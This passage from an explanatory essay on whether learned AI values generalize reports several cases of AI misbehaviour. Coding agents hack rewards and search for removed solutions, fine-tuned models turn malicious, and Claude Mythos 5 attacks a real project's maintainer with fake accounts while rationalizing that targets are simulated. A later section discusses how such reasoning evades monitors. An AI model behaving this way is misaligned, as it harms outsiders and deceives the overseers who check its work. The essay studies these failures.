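With a closer proxy, x + 1.5y, the robot would run out of time at x = 4 and y = 6. It would then move hours from x to y, and the true reward would rise to its maximum of 20. So reaching a limit can turn the path towards the true objective or away from it, depending on how accurate the proxy is. Each new limit changes the direction again, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows as optimization continues.

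The proxy in this example gives the two tasks the wrong weights from the beginning, rather than getting worse in unfamiliar situations. This is a failure of approximation, since v and u already differ by up to 10 points across the possible plans. A test that varied the balance between the tasks would expose the error, but a test that used only plans from the first stage would not, because the two scores rise in exact proportion there.

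Karwowski and colleagues also worked out when to stop optimizing. Someone who knows the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward can stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change drops below a threshold that depends on that angle. Stopping there prevented every fall in the true reward in their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. In the robot example, the angle between x + 2y and 2x + y is about 37 degrees. A designer who had the better proxy but allowed for an error of 37 degrees would stop the robot at x = 4 and y = 6, and get 16 instead of 20.

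### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a test of whether a system that performs excellently in ordinary cases still does so when something searches for its mistakes. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from any position, and KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead for positions with high estimates. The estimate is a learned proxy for winning, and it generalizes well enough to make KataGo far stronger than the best human players.

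Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internals. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without any search, to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that method, they trained a new adversary that led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, yet amateurs can beat it. Human experts have since copied its method and consistently beaten several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

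In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in place: KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which is a different type of network. Newly trained attackers defeated all three defences. The table shows some of the results and the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

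| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
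| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The program that came out of the nine rounds beat all eight earlier attackers, and more search made every version harder to beat. But the new attacker in the last row needed less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defence. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, with differences in size or shape that a human would hardly notice. An amateur can defend against all of them once the idea has been explained, but KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. None of the defences held in these tests, which cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024.

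More than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play had not corrected the fault in KataGo's estimates. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play let the fault persist, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way may never try the ones that would reveal it. KataGo also had advantages that most AI systems lack, since Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

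KataGo's search is not aimed at finding mistakes in its own estimates, and it beats ordinary opponents. Finding those mistakes took an opponent with a different goal. An AI trained to get high scores from a reward model is in that opponent's position, because training rewards it for exploiting any mistake that raises its score. The Go results are therefore better evidence of how many such mistakes can survive in an excellent network than of how often a system will run into them by itself.

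### Reward hacking by coding agents

AI developers now train many coding systems by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, instead of using a reward model's scores. This avoids the reward model's errors, but tests are still a proxy for working software, and a system can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of small open models, two models began cheating just as their true reward levelled off, and two others began as it dropped.

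Agents based on leading models from late 2025 often hacked their rewards on long optimization tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of 70.5 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on Kernel-Bench, where the agent tries to make code run faster on graphics processors. On ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization puzzles, the average across models was 44.1 per cent. As in the reward-model experiments, the gap between the measured score and real performance widened when the agents had more steps. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often than the other models on Kernel-Bench but had the largest average gap, so the frequency of hacking does not fully measure the harm.

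One version of an intervention called retrospection reduced the rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that better rewards and larger models each reduced hacking and worked best together. Even with clean data, an improved reward and 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 11.9 per cent. The largest model still did badly with a worse reward, so size did not make up for it.

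More recent models still look for shortcuts when a task is hard enough. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave 20 difficult problems from large software projects to a group of models that included versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi. Gui had removed the real solutions from the computer and cut off its internet access. Nearly every model tried to find the solutions anyway instead of working them out, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They rarely did this on easy problems. Gui thinks the models learned this habit earlier, in training environments where the answers were accessible.

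Gui chose problems that models solve only some of the time, and Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench reward endless small improvements, so none of these rates describes everyday programming. Many of the flaws that coding agents exploit are also simpler than a reward model's strange errors. An incomplete test or a leaked answer is present from the start, and a careful engineer could find it by inspecting the task. A developer who tests agents only on easy problems could still miss it, because agents gain little by cheating on those problems.

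## Does the success of machine learning at faces carry over to values?

The success at faces carries over in part. Networks trained on photographs learn what a face looks like without leaving out anything important, and networks trained on human writing and behaviour may learn human values just as completely. But a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a search for the image that a trained network scores highest often produces a pattern that does not look like a face.

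### Grace's argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made the optimistic case as part of a longer list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. It has four steps:

1. Yudkowsky's examples show that value is ruined if someone removes a whole component of it. Faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face.
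2. Leaving out the nose is a mistake that children make when they draw from memory. Leaving out boredom is a mistake that people make when they write down human values from memory.
3. Networks that learn from photographs don't make this kind of mistake. Almost none of the portraits on This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, have anything blatantly wrong with them.
4. AI systems now learn from data, so their mistakes about values should also be small distortions and not missing parts.

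Grace also thinks that small distortions may be harmless. People probably differ somewhat in their values even after ideal deliberation, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, you could expect the future it chose to be no worse than one chosen by some other person. She asks whether the distance d between what an AI values and what its makers intended is small enough. More data should reduce it. The main exception is an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

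She adds that she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a moral disaster if an AI spread a slightly different concept of justice across the universe.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Grace guesses that writing values down by hand was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. The third is true of ordinary use. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo, but she expects that developers could make such failures rare. One green face in 10,000 would be excellent for a website, but not for a search for the highest-scoring face if the score happened to favour green ones. The website is therefore not enough to support the fourth step, which assumes that producing a typical face and judging an outcome are the same skill.

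### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AI systems can work out what a face is, but that of all possible images, the one a network rates as most face-like doesn't look much like a human face. He said he would be impressed once it did.

Other readers thought this test had nothing to do with how face generators work. The website used a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs. To make a new portrait, the website draws new random numbers and shows whatever the generator produces, without comparing portraits to keep the one with the highest score.

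Soares's defenders answered that an AI pursuing a goal does have to compare options. Someone who wants to write a really good essay needs to know what makes an essay good, not just what essays are usually like. One defender expected the most probable essay to be a single word, or one word repeated up to the length limit.

The generator did learn by raising a score, since training rewards it for images that the discriminator classifies as photographs. This works because the discriminator keeps learning too. If it accepts unrealistic images, further comparison with real photographs can train it to reject them. A reader predicted, without having tried it, that freezing the discriminator while continuing to train the generator would produce strange images. Retraining a reward model relies on the same kind of correction, but photographs of faces are much easier to get than reliable judgments of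 unfamiliar outcomes.

### What happens when people search for the best image

Researchers were running something like Soares's test years before this exchange. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the technique. Researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the activity of one part of an image classifier, a network that labels pictures. Without further constraints, the result is usually a dense, noisy pattern that strongly activates the network but is meaningless to people. To get recognizable pictures, researchers penalize fine-grained noise or require the image to keep its effect when it is shifted or rotated slightly. They can also use a model of what natural images look like, but the more that model contributes, the harder it is to tell how much of the picture came from the classifier.

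Combining a classifier with a model of natural images works very well for producing good pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol did this in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. In their method, a classifier nudges each step towards the requested subject. On larger images of everyday objects and animals, this guidance let their model substantially outperform the best adversarial networks.

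With guidance, the chance of generating an image is roughly proportional to p × cˢ, where p is the image's probability under the generator, c is the classifier's confidence that it shows the requested subject, and s is the strength of the guidance. Suppose c is 0.9 for an ordinary face and 0.9999 for some meaningless pattern, but the pattern's p is a million times lower. With s = 1, the pattern is still about 900,000 times less likely to appear than the face. The pattern becomes more likely than the face only when s exceeds about 131.

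So a good model of what is normal can limit the harm from optimizing a flawed score, up to some level of optimization pressure. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same mathematical form, with the original language model in place of the image generator. But a classifier's confidence cannot exceed 1, which limits how highly a meaningless pattern can score, while a reward model's score may have no upper limit.

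Developers can also try to repair the classifier itself. In adversarial training, they show it images with small changes calculated to fool it and teach it to label them correctly anyway. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that changing an image to raise such a classifier's score produces recognizable dogs, birds and other things, without a separate generator. This is the best evidence against the idea that a learned concept must turn into nonsense when something optimizes for it. However, they started each search from a blurry random image based on the subject's average appearance and limited how far the search could move from there. Their result shows that training can make a concept withstand much more optimization, but not that it would withstand an unlimited search. The Go programs trained against known attacks still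 lost to new ones.

### The most probable face

One of Soares's critics thought a fairer test would be to generate the most probable face. He set all the random inputs to a face generator to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal-looking person. Another reader pointed out that the most probable input need not produce the most probable image, and wanted the test done on the images themselves.

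In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) have since done this for diffusion models. They built a sampler that steers towards images with a high probability density under the model. Depending on how early the steering began, they got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a set of small photographs, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample was more probable. They also blurred photographs of real faces, which always made the photographs more probable under the model, and stronger blurring increased the probability further.

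A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so in practice people get about 60 heads and never 100. Similarly, a smooth, blurry face is more probable than any particular sharp one, but there are vastly more sharp faces, each with its own pores and stray hairs. In the face data, Karczewski and colleagues found a 97 per cent correlation between an image's probability and how little information it contained, estimated from the size of the compressed file.

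This does not settle the argument in Soares's favour. Probability measures how common an image is, not how face-like it is, and a blurry portrait is dull, whereas Soares expected something alien. But it does refute the hope that a model's most probable image must look normal if its samples do. A generator can be excellent at producing faces and still assign the highest probability to an image it would never produce.

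### Which skill does a planner need?

Modelling a distribution and scoring outcomes reliably under search place very different demands on a network. A generator that gives deformed faces a total probability of one in a million will produce one about once in a million samples, but if a scoring function overrates one image in a million, a thorough search may pick that image every time.

The dispute is over which of these skills a capable AI needs. Optimists can point out that people get a lot of useful work from systems that sample. A language model can write an essay by producing the kind of text a good writer would, without searching for the essay that maximizes some measure of quality. An AI could plan in the same way, by sampling from the plans that sensible people would make, and it would then need only the skill that face generators have already shown. Alex Turner objects to Soares's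 test on related grounds, arguing that agents don't look for whatever most strongly activates their own concepts.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think this fails for the most ambitious uses. A generator learns to produce more of what its data contains, and there are no examples of superhuman plans. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimize plans against a network that judges them, as one might optimize an image against a face discriminator, but current networks aren't robust to this. Another critic of Grace added that an AI could try many prompts on an image generator and keep the picture it rates highest. With enough attempts, this would also lead to unfamiliar images, even though they all came from a good generator.

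How reliable the judge must be depends on how far beyond the examples people want to go. A judge that rarely errs on sensible human plans may be good enough to pick the best of 1,000 of them. But if people want a plan that no human could have thought of, the judge has to be right about plans that no human has evaluated. The success of face generators supports the first use much more than the second.

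### Judging faces and judging futures

Ronny Fernandez raised a different objection, which another comment credits to Ege Erdil. People recognize human faces almost perfectly, so their judgments are an excellent guide for a network learning about faces. People are much worse at recognizing good futures, or plans that would lead to them. Some plans might look wonderful to us but be terrible, and a network that learned from our judgments would make the same mistake.

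Human judgment isn't perfect even with faces. *Seeing Faces in Things*, by Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, studies pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in coffee stains, clouds and other objects. This hardly weakens Fernandez's point, because someone who sees a face in a coffee stain normally knows it is only a stain, while someone who approves a bad plan may not learn that it is bad until it is too late to change it.

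Jenner and Treutlein develop a similar worry with an example from earlier research on getting AI systems to report what they know. An AI tampers with all the sensors that people use to monitor a situation, so everything appears to be fine when it isn't. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people rate each outcome by looking at a camera feed:

| Outcome | What the camera shows | True value u | People's rating |
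|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond, slightly out of focus | 100 | 98 |
| A thief has taken it and the AI has faked the feed | Diamond, perfectly clear | 0 | 100 |

A network that predicted these ratings perfectly would still rank the theft first. More data of the same kind and better machine learning would not help, because the network already matches the ratings exactly. Wentworth's bound depends on the network's error relative to u, which is still 100.

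Jenner and Treutlein accept that bound, so they agree with Grace that a small error at every outcome does little harm. They also think differences between people's values are mostly of this mild kind, since presumably everyone would object to the faked feed if they knew about it. But they worry that training produces a different kind of error, one that is tiny in ordinary situations and enormous in a few others. A goal that confuses "the diamond is safe" with "people believe the diamond is safe" is an example of the kind Grace requested, because it would look almost perfect until an AI could fake the feed. They add that things might still turn out well, because a system trained on such ratings won't necessarily adopt them as its goal.

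### Knowing human values and caring about them

Soares's second objection to the comparison with faces was that a system might have a good concept of human values and still not pursue them. Writers at MIRI have often made this point by saying that an AI will know what people want but won't care.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this leaves out a third possibility. Besides predicting human judgments in a way people can't access, or acting on those judgments, an AI might state them when asked, so that people could use its answers as a function for scoring outcomes. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought prediction would be hard for an advanced AI, and had always thought that getting it to act on the judgments would be. But he argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to get an AI to state them in this way.

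Barnett supported this with MIRI's own stories. In one by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which an enchanted broom floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. Soares called this a pretty realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, didn't make such mistakes. It usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that AI systems would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than it had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

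Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because developers have no reliable way to put even a simple goal into an AI's preferences, and a complicated goal gives them much more to get wrong.

Another participant suggested that language models might make the goal simple again, because a program could ask GPT what is good instead of containing a full description of human values. A defender of MIRI's position answered that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger would know little about the decision and couldn't keep up with an AI that makes thousands of decisions, whereas developers could build a language model into the planner and have it check every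 step.

Either way, the language model's answers would be a proxy, with the same weaknesses as any other. Barnett had shown that such answers are good in ordinary cases, which makes the genie's kind of mistake much less likely. Soares thought it was easy to know to call for help when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but hard to find a concept that remains good when a powerful AI optimizes for it. He didn't think ordinary people could do that directly either. Sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly, by telling the AI to work out what they would want after long reflection. But if the AI relied on a language model's imitation of that reflection, subtle flaws in the imitation could grow into large differences in the final goal.

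Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, and asked for an example of something people could do that models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares's main prediction was that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with such indirect methods by itself, though he said this was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

Others doubted that anyone could tell whether GPT-4 cared. One commenter asked what evidence would distinguish a model that only predicts human preferences from one that acts on them. If developers can make a model less inclined to flatter people, for example, that might be evidence of control over its motives. A sceptic answered that the model only produces probabilities for the next word, and that programmers decide how to use them. A third commenter was willing to say that current models care about people's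 preferences, but thought the open question was whether they care robustly. By this he meant that they have no competing goals, keep the right goal in new situations and don't fail under much greater optimization pressure. On this view, whether an AI cares about human values depends largely on how well its behaviour generalizes.

The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a recent version of the pessimistic view, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The essay accepts that the concern has force but argues that it is less worrying than they think, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

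Wentworth's comparison between training and evolution is imperfect, which gives some reason for hope. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal. A network that has learned from human writing already has concepts such as honesty and harm when developers begin to shape its behaviour. Training could build on those concepts, though we need evidence from the behaviour of actual language models to know how often it does.

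## Do the values of language models carry over to situations unlike their training?

Developers train a language model until it tends to behave well, rather than giving it a list of values to look up. These tendencies, or dispositions, approximate the values the developers wanted. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that a little training on one narrow task can change a model's dispositions in almost every situation. In other tests, models attempted serious attacks during long tasks, although the same models called those attacks harmful when asked.

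### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered the first effect by accident while studying models that write insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model a little extra training) on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the resulting paper in *Nature*, reports that the new model wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

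The questions were harmless, such as what to do when bored. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes some of the answers. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans. It advised someone who was tired of their husband to poison him. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9 per cent. Betley and his colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

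The effect is uneven. The same model refused to give a recipe for napalm, so at least one habit from its earlier safety training survived. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, misbehaved only when the researchers asked it for code, while some newer and more capable models gave bad answers up to about half the time. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, stressed that someone had deliberately altered these models and that ordinary commercial assistants don't behave this way by default.

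Other kinds of training data can have similar effects to insecure code. Betley's group found this with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an immoral one. If so, a network may fit the data more easily by becoming a generally bad character than by learning one isolated bad habit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal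 activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

### Changing what the bad behaviour means

For comparison, Betley's group trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model still learned to write flawed code, but the researchers saw no broad misalignment. The model trained on the original data therefore seems to have generalized the deceit of giving someone flawed code without telling them.

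In a November 2025 study, Anthropic examined models that learned to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning. Learning to cheat on coding tasks made the models misaligned in other ways too. The researchers reduced this spread by changing the training instructions to say that reward hacking was allowed on those tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats when it has permission is following instructions, so the training is less likely to turn it into the sort of character that breaks rules.

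Inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied it alongside two others: mixing harmless data in with the bad, and training on harmless data afterwards. All three could make a model look well behaved on the usual questions, but the misbehaviour came back when the questions resembled the bad training data. After inoculation prompting, the inoculating instruction itself could trigger the misbehaviour, as could an instruction of similar form with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, made this rarer but did not eliminate it. Those conditions are closer to Anthropic's, so the effect may be weaker in real development than in most of these experiments.

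In one of the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained something poisonous, and the rest were safe. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no malicious answers. From those 800 answers alone, one could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of malicious answers to such questions was below about 0.4 per cent. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were malicious.

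Fluri and colleagues warned about this kind of hidden error in reward models, but here the error is in the language model's own behaviour. A developer who knew about the fish recipes could test for the error, but bad examples can get into a large training set unnoticed, and then nobody knows which topics to test.

### Do good dispositions spread too?

If a model links insecure code with cruelty because it has learned what bad behaviours have in common, it should also have learned what good behaviours have in common. Training it on a few kinds of good behaviour might then improve its behaviour in general. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the results show developers can steer a model very effectively towards "whatever objective you want". OpenAI found that further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment.

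Some of the best evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They tested each model both with plain questions and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Share of insecure code in the training data | Model | Malicious answers, plain questions | Malicious answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
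| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on nine bad examples for every good one still answered plain questions almost as well as if they had never seen the bad ones. But the good examples were conversations and the bad ones were insecure code, and the models showed each kind of behaviour mainly in contexts that resembled the training for it. The good behaviour did not carry over to the same questions formatted as code. Even training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards did not remove the effect of the insecure code.

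OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a more direct test. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. At this stage, researchers trained one version of a model on aligned documents and another on misaligned ones. The two versions behaved differently in situations close to the documents but scored about the same on more realistic conversations and tasks. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to instil good values this way, though it also means the misaligned documents did little lasting damage. OpenAI tested only some forms of the method and remains hopeful about others.

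It is harder to show that good dispositions carry over to new situations than that bad ones do. GPT-4o already gave no malicious answers to Betley's main set of questions, so no amount of good training could have improved its score. That score may be evidence of good dispositions carrying over, since few developers would think to train a model on how to answer a user who has had enough of their husband. But outsiders can't check whether GPT-4o was trained on such questions, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

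### Replaying an attack on a real project

Betley's models went wrong because someone had trained them on bad examples. In a more worrying case in July 2026, a model that nobody had tampered with misbehaved during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*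 (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". This could mean that it wrongly believed they were part of the exercise. If so, its values were sound, and better information should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. In each replay, they then either let Mythos 5 carry on with the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the task allowed.

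After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section banning the attack to the model's own summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, still far below the rate without the ban. So Mythos 5 responded much more to a prohibition than to the facts that justified it. That is a poor sign for situations its developers have not foreseen, because nobody will have written a prohibition for them. A ban might work better in the main instructions, where people would normally put it.

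Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison,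 including less capable ones, so lack of ability does not explain them. When Anthropic investigated separate incidents of its own, it found a similar bias and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but their evidence is indirect because they don't know the details of that training. Their results also come only from cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack systems, and a model might stay within its limits more reliably in other work.

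To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model stuck on a cybersecurity task could attack an outsider to get further. The table shows how often each model took the attack to its final stage, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Reached the final stage | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
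| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have correctly inferred that its attacks would hurt nobody, but they still went beyond its instructions.

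### Does alignment or capability generalize further?

Soares expects models to go wrong in roughly this way on a much larger scale. He argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Many kinds of training, he says, teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic are the same for apples and for bags. An AI that is learning to think well therefore tends towards general competence from many starting points. He sees no comparable force that draws its goals towards the ones its developers intended, since an AI can be good at pursuing almost anything.

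He also expects growing competence to undo earlier alignment training. An AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with that goal. A weak system may keep the habit because it never notices the conflict. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a stage at which an AI becomes able to reshape the world in domains far from its training and stops behaving well.

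Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He pointed out that judging whether a situation is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, so developers need to add comparatively little. And an AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad, whereas no such rule will make it competent at an unfamiliar task. On this view, an AI should be able to recognize a bad plan well before it can carry one out.

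The replays support Millidge's view about judgment. Given enough information, Mythos 5 could identify an attack as wrong in a situation its developers had probably never imagined. But Millidge's conclusion also requires an AI to act on its judgment, and Mythos 5 did not. An AI could be cautious in the way he describes, but Mythos 5 instead resolved its doubts in whichever way let it continue.

Developers could close the gap by having a second copy of the model approve each step. That might work when the facts are plain, since most models answered correctly in that case. It would have been less reliable in the original incident, because Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated when it lacked the added information. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has the same problem if it accepts the model's excuses. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's own monitor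 would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason.

Soares's account fits some of the evidence and conflicts with the rest. In the 100 scenarios, the rate of completed attacks rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for the more capable Mythos 5, and from zero to 7 and then 32 per cent across three OpenAI models. These models had improved more at long tasks than at respecting limits. But Anthropic's later models, including Mythos 5.1, hardly ever completed an attack. If their values had improved, then capability and good behaviour can rise together. The researchers can't be sure the values improved, because these models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment.

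The apparent motive was different too. Soares expects trained limits to fail because they obstruct the AI's own goals, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have been trying too hard to finish the task people had given it. This is still a failure to generalize, but developers can address it directly by rewarding models for stopping when the only way to continue is forbidden.

Emergent misalignment also counts against the idea that nothing draws an AI's goals in any particular direction. Training on flawed code, bad medical advice or numbers with sinister associations pushed models towards much the same character, though these data have little in common on the surface. Goals and habits evidently come in clusters, including the helpful assistant that developers want. But training on 6,000 bad examples can move a model out of that cluster, and good data may bring it only part of the way back. Soares argues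 that competence is different because an AI with false beliefs keeps running into evidence that corrects them. If it designs a bridge with bad arithmetic, the bridge falls down, but it gets no such correction from a cruel plan that works.

### Options that no model has had

These experiments can't settle what a much more capable AI would do, because they cover only the choices that present models can make. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 completed an attack in the 100 scenarios, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or outside its task. A more able model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might get past the obstacles, and its values would then determine whether it completed the attack.

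No model has had a reliable way to escape human control, so good behaviour so far can't show what a model would do if it had one. Researchers can simulate an escape route, but the result is informative only if the model believes the route is real, or would act the same way if it did. Each new ability also adds outcomes that Wentworth's bound has to cover, and nobody has measured the error for those outcomes.

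Soares therefore doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He expects models to keep improving on tests of alignment until alignment fails. He concedes the inconvenient consequence that sceptics of his view may remain sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without the failure he predicts.

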